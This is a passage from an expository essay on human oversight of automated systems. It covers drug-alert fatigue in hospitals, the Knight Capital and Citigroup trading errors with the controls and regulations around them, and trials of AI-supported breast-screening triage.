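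Across the studies in Poly and colleagues' review, the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The range was 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for alerts about interactions between drugs. Some of this variation must come from differences in the alerts and in the reviewers' standards.

Clinicians can fail to act on most of the alerts that deserve action even when most of their overrides are appropriate. In one intensive-care study in the review, clinicians overrode 93% of dose alerts, and reviewers judged 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. Out of 1,000 such alerts, clinicians would accept 70 and override 930, about 104 of them wrongly. Even if all 70 accepted alerts deserved action, clinicians would have acted on only 70 of the 174 that did, or about 40%. In another intensive-care study, the override rate was 96.8% and only 43.9% of overrides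 were appropriate, so by the same calculation clinicians acted on at most about 6% of the alerts that deserved action.

Five of the 23 studies looked at harm, and all five linked inappropriate alert overrides to more adverse drug events, although such overrides don't always hurt the patient.

### Why most alerts are false

Some of the alert software is bad, but even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when faults are rare, as with the monitor for bad payments.

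Suppose that one order in 10,000 contains a dangerous fault, and that a detector catches 99% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of good orders. In a million orders, the detector flags 99 of the 100 faulty ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones. Only about one in 100 of these 10,098 alerts is real, so a clinician who dismissed every alert unread would be right about 99% of the time.

In general, if f is the fraction of orders with a fault, s the share of faults the detector catches and a its false-alarm rate, then the share of alerts that are real is

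**s × f / (s × f + a × (1 − f))**

When unsafe prescriptions are rare, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the catch rate. If 100 in a million prescriptions are unsafe, raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% adds one real alert, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% removes about 9,000 false ones.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports on a system that produced 39,286 alerts for 374,133 medication orders. Reviewers checked 382 of the alerts against patients' records and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. They had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts among all alerts was probably higher.

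A hospital can cut false alarms by raising the threshold for an alert, but it then misses more faults. The table shows this trade-off for the same million orders, assuming that the detector gives each order a risk score, that the scores of good and faulty orders follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the hospital changes only the threshold.

| False-alarm rate | Faults flagged (of 100) | Faults missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
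|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 94 | 6 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 82 | 18 | 100 | 45% |
| 0.001% | 65 | 35 | 10 | 87% |

The top row flags the most faults, but a flagged fault does no good if the clinician dismisses the alert. If clinicians act on half of the real alerts in the top row, they stop about 50 faults. If they act on 90% of those in the third row, where nearly half the alerts are real, they stop 74. Moving from the first row to the third stops more faults as long as it makes clinicians at least 1.2 times as likely to act on a real alert. Hospitals rarely know how much more likely it would make them, and a manager will find it harder to justify removing an alert that would have saved someone than leaving it in.

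### Is it the workload or the repetition?

The cause of alert fatigue determines how far attention recovers when alerts become rarer. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of two explanations. The first, *cognitive overload*, is that people get too much information to sort the useful from the useless. The second, *desensitisation*, is that people respond less to an alert the longer they have been exposed to it, whatever else is on the screen.

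One study used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at primary-care clinics in and around New York, covering 326,203 drug alerts and about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians with more patients or more visits didn't accept fewer alerts. But for each extra reminder per visit, a clinician was 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year rose by five percentage points.

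These effects are for reminders. The pattern for drug alerts looked similar, but clinicians accepted less than 1% of them, so acceptance could hardly fall further. Nearly a third of the drug alerts were repeats, and clinicians who had overridden an alert the first time overrode its repeats 99.9% of the time. That may be sensible, since a doctor who has already decided that a patient can take two drugs together has no reason to reconsider every month. But dismissing the same alert every month also trains the doctor to do so without reading it.

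Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitisation. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one lost acceptance after an early peak, and it was for a flu vaccine that many patients had probably had elsewhere by then. But six is a small number, and in an earlier study they cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. They also couldn't tell appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones. In a study they cite that could, the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts arriving at the same moment.

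Some narrowly targeted alerts keep working for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes alerts that appear when a doctor orders certain painkillers for a patient whose genes slow the drug's breakdown. Doctors accepted 1,479 of the 2,361 alerts, and the yearly acceptance rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. These alerts are rare and specific, and they contain a fact the doctor is unlikely to remember.

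### How many alarms one person can handle

For refineries and chemical plants, two widely used references on alarm management, the ISA-18.2 standard and the EEMUA 191 guide, treat about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for one operator and about two as the most an operator can manage.

Hospitals easily exceed that limit. PSNet cites a study of intensive-care monitors that works out at 187 warnings per patient per day, or about one every eight minutes. A nurse with two such patients gets more than the industrial maximum. The primary-care clinicians in Ancker's study typically got about four alerts and reminders per visit. At 20 minutes per visit, that rate equals the plant operator's limit, and the clinician also has a patient to examine.

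The industrial limits are only a rough guide for prescribers, because responding to alarms is a large part of a plant operator's job. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* points out that there's little evidence on how many irrelevant alerts are tolerable for prescribers. Many hospitals have simply switched on the main types of alert their software offers.

Cockpit designers are much stricter and show pilots only highly consequential alerts. This may explain why nearly all the pilots in the simulated engine-fire study obeyed a false warning, while the UCSF doctor dismissed a true one. People learn from experience how seriously to take an alarm. A hospital that makes its alerts rare and credible should therefore expect a few more clinicians to follow a wrong one.

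### Removing, muting and ranking alerts

Wachter proposes going through the alerts one by one and deleting those that everybody clicks away. One children's hospital removed irrelevant interaction alerts, and its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, according to a study that Ancker and colleagues cite. The share of alerts accepted therefore doubled, from 7% to 14%, but that can happen without pharmacists becoming more attentive. If they accept 70 alerts out of 1,000 and the hospital deletes 500 that they always override, they will accept 70 out of 500, which is 14%, and be interrupted 500 fewer times. Learning whether attention improved would require tracking how they handled the alerts that remained.

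PSNet reports that software developers have been reluctant to delete alerts because a patient harmed without a warning might sue. The developer bears that risk, while clinicians and their patients have to deal with each additional useless alert.

Ancker's results suggest suppressing repeated alerts. That seems safe enough for a drug interaction that a doctor has already considered, but it is riskier when the patient's condition is changing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* modelled the effect of muting a sepsis alert for a while after it first appears. With muting, the prediction model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a patient who will develop sepsis above one who won't) fell to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Patients who went on to develop sepsis had often set off an early false alarm, and muting then hid the later alerts,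 when treatment was urgent.

Tiering ranks alerts by severity and lets only the most severe interrupt the doctor. A hospital can then tolerate many false alarms about lethal errors but few about minor ones. Tiering would have helped at UCSF, where the alert for a 38-fold overdose looked like every other alert. But clinicians override "critical" alerts too, so the top tier has to stay small. The evidence for tiering is also thin. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that it has been shown to be feasible in single-site studies.

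A hospital can also send alerts to someone other than the prescriber. In one study, software warned pharmacists when a dose was wrong for the patient's kidneys, and the rate of dosing errors was 33%, against 49% in the control group. In another, pharmacists and clinical pharmacologists reviewed alerts about metformin, a diabetes drug, and asked the prescribers of 240 patients to reduce or stop it. The prescribers agreed for 191 of them. *A clinical decision support system promotes the appropriate use of drugs* summarises both studies. Their results are better evidence than an override rate, since the first study measured errors and the second counted changes to treatment. They also fit the cockpit finding that people monitor well when monitoring is their main task. However, pharmacists can still receive a large number of alerts, and those in this role at UCSF received 160,000 a month.

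### Hard blocks

A hard block would have stopped the UCSF order however tired everyone was. Hard blocks are attractive for severe faults because they don't depend on the clinician's attention.

A hard block also removes the clinician's judgement. In the intensive-care study where 88.8% of overrides of dose alerts were appropriate, turning every dose alert into a hard block would have stopped about eight justified orders for every unjustified one. Some patients would have waited for a drug they needed while someone found a way round the software. A hard block therefore suits only orders that are never right, and an order for 38 times the normal dose of an antibiotic is a good candidate. Trading firms face a similar choice about absurdly large share orders.

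Hospitals can also make an override harder without forbidding it. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, studied a system at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan that requires a password to override an alert. This should at least stop physicians from clicking past alerts by reflex, though entering the password also becomes automatic with enough repetition.

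### Machine-learning filters

Setting an alert threshold to miss fewer faults causes more false alarms, and vice versa. A better detector can reduce both, which is the aim of filters that learn from past prescriptions what a normal order looks like for a given kind of patient.

*Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reports that MedGuard, a system of this kind, raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and that doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts. Another system, MedAware, raised alerts on 0.4% of prescriptions on a hospital ward, and doctors accepted 43% of those alerts. These acceptance rates contrast sharply with the override rates above. But the MedGuard study had no comparison group, and some of the accepted alerts led doctors to add a missing diagnosis to the record, which is useful but not the same as preventing an overdose.

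*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* compares MedAware with the older rule-based software at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts, and they were five times more clinically relevant. If that means five times the share of relevant alerts, the older system still produced about 20 times as many relevant alerts, among far more irrelevant ones. Whether patients are safer with MedAware depends on how serious the relevant alerts it didn't produce were and how many of them doctors acted on.

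The two kinds of software also find different errors. In a study at two medical centres in Boston, the existing software would not have raised 68.2% of MedAware's alerts. Reviewers judged 79.7% of a random sample of MedAware's alerts clinically valid. This is a reason to run the learned filter alongside a short list of strict rules instead of replacing one with the other.

Some filters learn from how individual prescribers have responded to past alerts, so they stop showing alerts that people usually dismiss. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that overriding can become a habit. When it does, the responses partly reflect the alert fatigue that the filter is meant to reduce. A filter trained on responses to alerts at UCSF in 2013 would have counted the overdose alert as two more examples of an alert nobody needed. It would be safer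 to train filters on cases that reviewers have checked against patients' charts, and to periodically enter test orders with known errors to see which ones still produce an alert.

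## Automated share trading: Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

An investor who wants to sell shares usually sends an order to a broker, whose computers pass it to an exchange, which matches it with someone else's order to buy. Selling a large number of shares all at once would push the price down, so software usually splits a large "parent" order into many small "child" orders and decides when and where to send each one. As the child orders trade, the exchange sends reports back to the software, which calculates how many shares are left to sell.

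People decide on many of the parent orders, but nobody could approve each child order. When a router (the software that sends out child orders) malfunctioned at the American broker Knight Capital in 2012, it made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes. At one second per trade, a person would have needed about 1,100 hours to approve them all. Traders and monitoring desks are therefore on the loop, which means they watch positions and alerts and can cancel orders. Even if they notice a fault within minutes, they may be too late.

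### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange launched a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written new router code so its customers could take part. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

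*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what went wrong. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg, which would then have kept sending child orders indefinitely if it had run. In late July 2012 Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages, and a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

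From 8:01 on the morning of the launch, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to fix the fault before it did any damage.

After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders and repeatedly sent child orders for them. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that these customer orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

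When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to an order. Knight had given this account a $2 million limit but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these trades came from.

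The technology team searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders then set off Power Peg on those servers too. The mistake was understandable, since a fault on the morning of a new release usually suggests a problem with the release.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought a net $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold a net $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost over $460 million on these positions. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

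### The time budget for a correction

Dividing $460 million by 45 minutes gives an average loss of about $10 million a minute, or $170,000 a second, which shows roughly how much even a short discussion could cost. The average is only a rough guide because the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight got out of the positions, and the failed repair probably made the later minutes more expensive than the earlier ones.

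A correction has to fit into a time budget, which runs from the start of the fault to the point where the harm becomes unacceptable:

**noticing + diagnosing + deciding + acting ≤ time until serious harm**

If Knight could have tolerated a loss of $20 million, it would have had about two minutes for all four steps. The chance of correcting a noticed fault in time (c in the earlier formula) depends on how much of the available time is left when someone notices it.

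The SEC doesn't time each step, but its findings suggest where the delays arose. Senior staff noticed the problem fairly quickly, because they saw the positions at the opening. Staff were slow to diagnose the fault and got it wrong. Deciding what to do was hard because Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. It also had no procedure for halting the router when the router behaved abnormally.

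A broker can stop sending orders first and look for the cause afterwards, whereas the Air France crew had to understand what their aircraft was doing before they acted, because the wrong response could crash it. If Knight had stopped after 20 minutes, it would still have owned billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares, but fewer than it ended up with.

Knight would have done better still if its $2 million limit could have stopped orders. Its unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so the limit would have taken effect within about a second.

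### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell a $58 million basket of European shares but created an order for $444 billion. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated and fined the firm a total of nearly £62 million. Each published its account in a *Final Notice* (2024).

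The first error at Citigroup was a person's typing mistake, and the selling algorithm worked as the bank expected. The case is therefore a test of the controls meant to stop such a mistake from reaching the market.

The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684. The trader then checked a field that normally shows the basket's value, but its data feed was down, so the software used a price of minus one. The field showed minus 58,000,000, which looked right for a $58 million sale. Other fields on the screen showed the true total.

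At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which the trader could see 18 without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks and the other 646 were soft blocks. Reading them all would have required scrolling through 40 screens. The trader could instead click "Override soft warnings", and did. The most useful warning, about the value of the whole basket, was at the bottom of the list. Because of the missing data, it showed only that the value "cannot be found". A second pop-up showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

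This trader was a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, since nothing would have reached the market without those clicks. The automatic controls did far more to limit the damage:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163bn |
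| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the cancellation. That was 0.3% of the mistaken order but 24 times what the trader meant to sell. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The hard blocks let so much through because Citigroup had set them too loosely. One stopped any order for a single stock above $2 billion, about 34 times the value of the entire intended basket. The London desk had no hard block on a basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and its 2022 limit of $4 billion would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup added the same block in London 11 days after the incident.

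### Who noticed, and when

The staff who normally monitored these trades were on leave. At 08:48, eight minutes before the order, they handed over to a desk that usually looked after outside clients' trades. Within seconds of the order, that desk's system showed 284 alerts about unusually large orders, but nobody escalated them. The staff there were answering clients' questions about the falling market, and they called other trading desks and read newswires to find out why it was falling. They did not learn that their own firm was involved until after the trader had cancelled the order.

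Another team monitored trading for signs of disorder, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 34 minutes after selling began and 20 minutes after the cancellation. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake at 09:07, while checking that a junior colleague had booked a different entry correctly. The risk screen should have shown a positive position of about $1.1 billion, but it showed minus $800 million, and the figure was changing fast. The trader went back to the order, saw the error and cancelled the order at 09:10:30, after several attempts.

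So noticing took a little over ten minutes, and diagnosing, deciding and acting took three and a half between them. The last three steps went much faster than at Knight, probably because the person who noticed had entered the order and could cancel it. But the noticing was luck. If the selling had carried on at its average pace until the 09:31 email, Citigroup would have sold roughly another $2 billion of shares. (That may be too high, since the system was suspending orders as it went.)

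### Limits, kill switches and halts

A firm can't rely on people to notice and diagnose a fault when each minute costs millions, so regulators require controls that act without waiting for a person. In the United States, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), usually called the market-access rule, requires brokers to have automatic **pre-trade limits**, which check an order before it leaves the firm. These limits must be reasonably designed to stop orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

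The rule already applied to Knight in August 2012. Knight's compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive signed the certificate in March 2012. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, about what it had lost every 70 seconds, on average, that August morning. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

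A **kill switch** cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders at once. The FCA lists it among the requirements for firms that trade by algorithm. It lets staff act before they know the cause of a problem, but someone still has to notice the problem and be willing to use the switch.

An earlier incident at Citigroup shows how long that can take. In May 2021 an exchange noticed that the firm was sending it about 600 orders a second for a single stock, according to the PRA. An IT team at Citigroup asked the trading desk for approval before cancelling the parent order. The cancellation was complete 18 minutes after the exchange noticed, by which time the system had generated 1,066,493 child orders. At 600 a second, more than half of them came during those 18 minutes.

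Citigroup's own monitoring staff had noticed nothing because their alerts came from a check for duplicate orders that was switched off. A few months earlier, the firm had turned off some checks in its router because another system already did them, and a software bug turned off the duplicate-order check as well. A lack of alerts could have meant either that all was well or that the check was off, and a harmless test order would have shown which.

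**Exchange-wide trading halts** are a poor defence against one firm's error. In the United States, trading in all shares pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and ends for the day if it falls 20%. Knight pushed some shares up and others down, and the 4% fall during Citigroup's error would have been too small to trigger the American halt. Limits on how far a single share's price can move in a few minutes are more useful against such errors.

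People set all of these controls in advance, which is the kind of oversight Baum and Laux call anticipatory. Whoever chooses the $4 billion or the 7% can take a week, look at past trading and consult the risk department, while someone who discovers a runaway order has a minute or two.

But decisions taken in advance go out of date. One of Citigroup's controls suspended sales of a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic was making prices swing, and nobody reviewed it for two years. On the day of the mistaken order, the control suspended only eight stock orders, and the FCA found that the old setting would have suspended more. The PRA also found that traders on another desk had changed a limit on the size of their electronic quotes about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval, which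 they hadn't known they needed.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping trades can hurt people too. The Citigroup trader was selling shares to offset the risk of a client's trade, so blocking the correct $58 million order would have left the firm exposed to that risk. Knight's router handled 1% or more of all trading in listed US shares, and disconnecting it would have held up ordinary customers' orders. A tight limit also blocks legitimate orders most often on volatile days, when people may most need to trade. Citigroup presumably loosened its price control in 2020 for this reason.

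Trading halts can add to a panic, because investors who expect one may rush to sell before it starts. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it closed the market early on two days.

Wrongly blocking an order usually costs far less than wrongly executing one, because someone can release a blocked order a few minutes later, while an executed one may be impossible to undo. If blocking a good basket costs $100,000 on average through delay, a limit that prevents one $48 million loss pays for itself unless it also blocks more than 480 good baskets. A $4 billion limit on a desk that sells $58 million baskets would hardly ever block a good one.

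This reply works well for limits far outside the normal range of orders. It is weaker for a 5% price limit, which a busy day can easily trigger, and weaker still for exchange-wide halts, which stop thousands of people who have done nothing wrong. A firm can reduce the harm by stopping as little as possible. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority, describes responses ranging from stopping one algorithm in one share to using the kill switch. ESMA also expects firms to have a written procedure for orders that breach a limit but that the firm still wants to send. These orders need human approval, which is feasible because there should be very few of them.

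### Regulators' findings in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. The weaknesses were in the people and procedures around the controls. Some firms hadn't clearly defined who was responsible for the controls, some compliance staff didn't understand them well, and some firms tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) later disclosed that the regulator had required two firms to formally attest to their progress.

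ESMA reached a similar view of firms in the EU after a review prompted by the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. Most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but their practices varied and weren't always robust. Parts of ESMA's guidance address the kinds of failure seen at Knight and Citigroup. It says firms should check the running total of child orders against the parent order, which would have caught Power Peg. Overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as retyping the order details, and a burst of soft blocks should alert the monitoring staff. Traders shouldn't be able to avoid a hard block by splitting the order into smaller pieces.

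ESMA notes that some firms use machine learning, including generative AI, to produce trading signals that conventional algorithms then act on, often with no human intervention. It tells firms to account for the risks of these signals when they design their limits. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a major change that nobody has tested, and recommends that firms consider retesting after they retrain a model. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, though its list of high-risk uses comes up for review every year.

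FINRA, which oversees American brokers, added a section on generative AI to its annual report in December 2025. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA considers ongoing human monitoring of model output essential. It also suggests that firms may need to track the actions of autonomous AI agents and restrict which systems the agents can reach.

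Pre-trade limits should carry over to AI better than monitoring does, because they don't depend on understanding why an order exists. A block on orders above $4 billion stops a $444 billion order whether a trader or a language model produced it. But because the block checks only the size of each order, it wouldn't stop an AI system from making thousands of bad trades of ordinary size. A cap on total losses could stop those, but only after the firm's losses had reached the cap.

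## AI reading of breast-screening X-rays

A breast-screening X-ray can wait days to be read, whereas a runaway trading algorithm can lose millions before anyone reacts. The hard part of screening is noticing cancer. Fewer than one in a hundred screened women have it, and if everyone misses a case, the woman may not find out for a year or two.

European guidelines recommend **double reading**, in which two radiologists (doctors who specialise in medical images) read each woman's X-rays, or mammograms, and decide whether to clear her or recall her for more tests. Both radiologists are therefore in the loop. In Germany they read independently, and a consensus conference may settle difficult cases, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In Skåne, in southern Sweden, the second radiologist can see what the first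 concluded.

Nearly all of this reading finds no cancer. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier studies in which the second reader found 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or one for about every 2,300 readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, and an AI risk score that showed which examinations need a second reader would save radiologists a lot of time.

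### How the MASAI trial allocated readers

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) compared AI-supported screening with ordinary double reading at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women, aged 40 to 80, to one of the two methods. Sixteen radiologists read the images, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

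In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots. The researchers told the radiologists to look at the images before turning the marks on, and to recall every woman in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

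The software failed to analyse the images of 342 women. Those images went to ordinary double reading, which was a safe fallback because radiologists were still available to do it.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added data on cancers found later.

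| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings. Of the 83 extra recalls, 76 turned out to be cancer and seven were false alarms. The result is impressive, but it comes from one reading centre with one make of scanner, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. The trial also both removed a reader from most examinations and gave the remaining reader AI help, so it shows that the combination works but not how much each change contributed.

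### Why interval cancers matter most

An **interval cancer** is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the woman's next screening round or within two years of her last one. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening.

The number of cancers found at screening is a less reliable measure of success than the number of interval cancers, because screening also finds some tumours that would never have harmed anyone. A more sensitive system can find more of these without helping any patient. The number of interval cancers is also the closest available count of unnoticed screening errors. A missed breast cancer often causes symptoms that lead to a diagnosis, whereas a hospital has to review charts to learn which drug alerts its doctors wrongly dismissed.

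MASAI's main aim was to test whether AI-supported screening would increase interval cancers by more than 20%, a limit the researchers set in advance. The rate was 12% lower with AI, and the 95% confidence interval, from 35% lower to 18% higher, was within that limit. But the trial was too small to show that AI reduces interval cancers, as Gommers acknowledged in Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a range that includes zero.

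The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the remaining 65 or so would probably have been found at a later screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm. The higher sensitivity doesn't show how many were harmless, because sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding harmless tumours raises it too. It's reassuring that the AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers (the kind least likely to become dangerous) than the other group, with three in each.

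Many interval cancers also aren't anyone's mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier X-rays of 119 women with interval cancers. They saw potentially missed signs of cancer in 31% of cases and nothing in the other 69%, even with hindsight. The 20% margin is therefore looser than it sounds, because if 31% of interval cancers are misses and the rest are unavoidable, a 20% rise in the total would mean about 64% more misses.

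### The examinations with the lowest scores

A radiologist read every examination in both groups of MASAI. The trial therefore supports fewer human checks, and does not by itself support having none. It does suggest where a programme might try that first. Lång and colleagues broke down the results by risk score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

| AI risk score | Examinations | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
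|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

The three quarters of examinations with low AI scores yielded six of the 244 cancers. At 50 examinations an hour, the speed Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would spend about 100 hours reading these examinations for each cancer found. The second reading in ordinary screening finds more than twice as many cancers per hour, and some health systems already do without it.

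But six may be too low. The radiologists knew that these examinations had low scores, and the researchers intended this knowledge to make them raise fewer false alarms. Radiologists who didn't know the scores might have found a few more cancers. Of the 440 women recalled with scores of 1 to 9, 114 had reported a symptom such as a lump. A programme that leaves low-score images unread would need another way to respond to these women.

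### Leaving low-risk examinations unread

Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested this next step in Córdoba, Spain, in a trial called AITIC. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes how they applied both ordinary double reading and exception-based oversight to the same 31,301 examinations. Under exception-based oversight, Transpara classified every examination that scored 1 to 7 as normal with no human reader, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

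The AI strategy cut the reading workload by 63.6% and found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for double reading. It also recalled more women (5.5% compared with 4.8%), a larger increase than the researchers had agreed to accept.

The AI strategy found 54 cancers that double reading missed, and missed 24 that double reading found. Eleven of those 24 were in examinations that no radiologist would have read under the AI strategy. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), by ScreenPoint Medical, the company that makes Transpara, compares only those 11 with the 54. The fair comparison is between all 24 and the 54, and it still favours the AI strategy by a wide margin.

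However, the AI strategy's gain came from the AI-supported reading of the higher-risk images, and leaving the low-risk images unread reduced it. In 10 of the 11 low-score cancers, only one of the two ordinary readers had spotted anything, so a single radiologist reading those images would probably have found about six. That would have taken 19,917 more readings, or about 3,300 per cancer found. Whether that's worth it depends on what else the radiologists could do with the roughly 400 hours.

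AITIC couldn't measure interval cancers. Every woman also got ordinary double reading, so if the AI strategy missed a cancer that the radiologists saw, doctors treated it before it could surface later as an interval cancer. To measure these cancers, a trial would have to leave some women's images unread by radiologists and follow those women for two years. Simulations on stored images have the same limit. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a January 2026 review, covers one simulation in which the AI automatically cleared about half of the examinations.

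The case for going ahead anyway is that radiologists are scarce and already miss cancers, and the hours saved could go to women more likely to be ill. According to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Elías-Cabot and colleagues think their approach could be safe but called for more work on the legal and safety questions and careful thought about patients' trust.

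Another risk is that every hospital using the same software will miss the same cancers, whereas two radiologists often miss different ones. In MASAI, radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers (a type that can be subtle on an X-ray) with AI and 40 without. That difference could easily be chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a study that found no sign that these cancers tend to get low scores. But if the software did reliably give a type of cancer low scores, nobody in an AITIC-style programme would look at those X-rays.

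### Where regulators stood in 2026

European regulation moved ahead of this evidence in September 2026. According to Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, a certificate now allows software from the German company Vara to report normal breast screens in 32 European countries without a radiologist's review. Such a certificate lets a company sell a device for a stated use but doesn't require any screening programme to use it that way.

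The main published evidence on Vara's software is the nationwide German study of 463,094 women. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without. The comparison is weaker than a randomised one because the radiologists chose when to use the software. They also still read the examinations it labelled normal.

Approval also depends on the product. AITIC tested Transpara, but ScreenPoint Medical stated in March 2026 that neither the product's American clearance nor its European certificate covers use without a reader. In the United States, federal rules have also long required a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram.

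### Drift, updates and missing images

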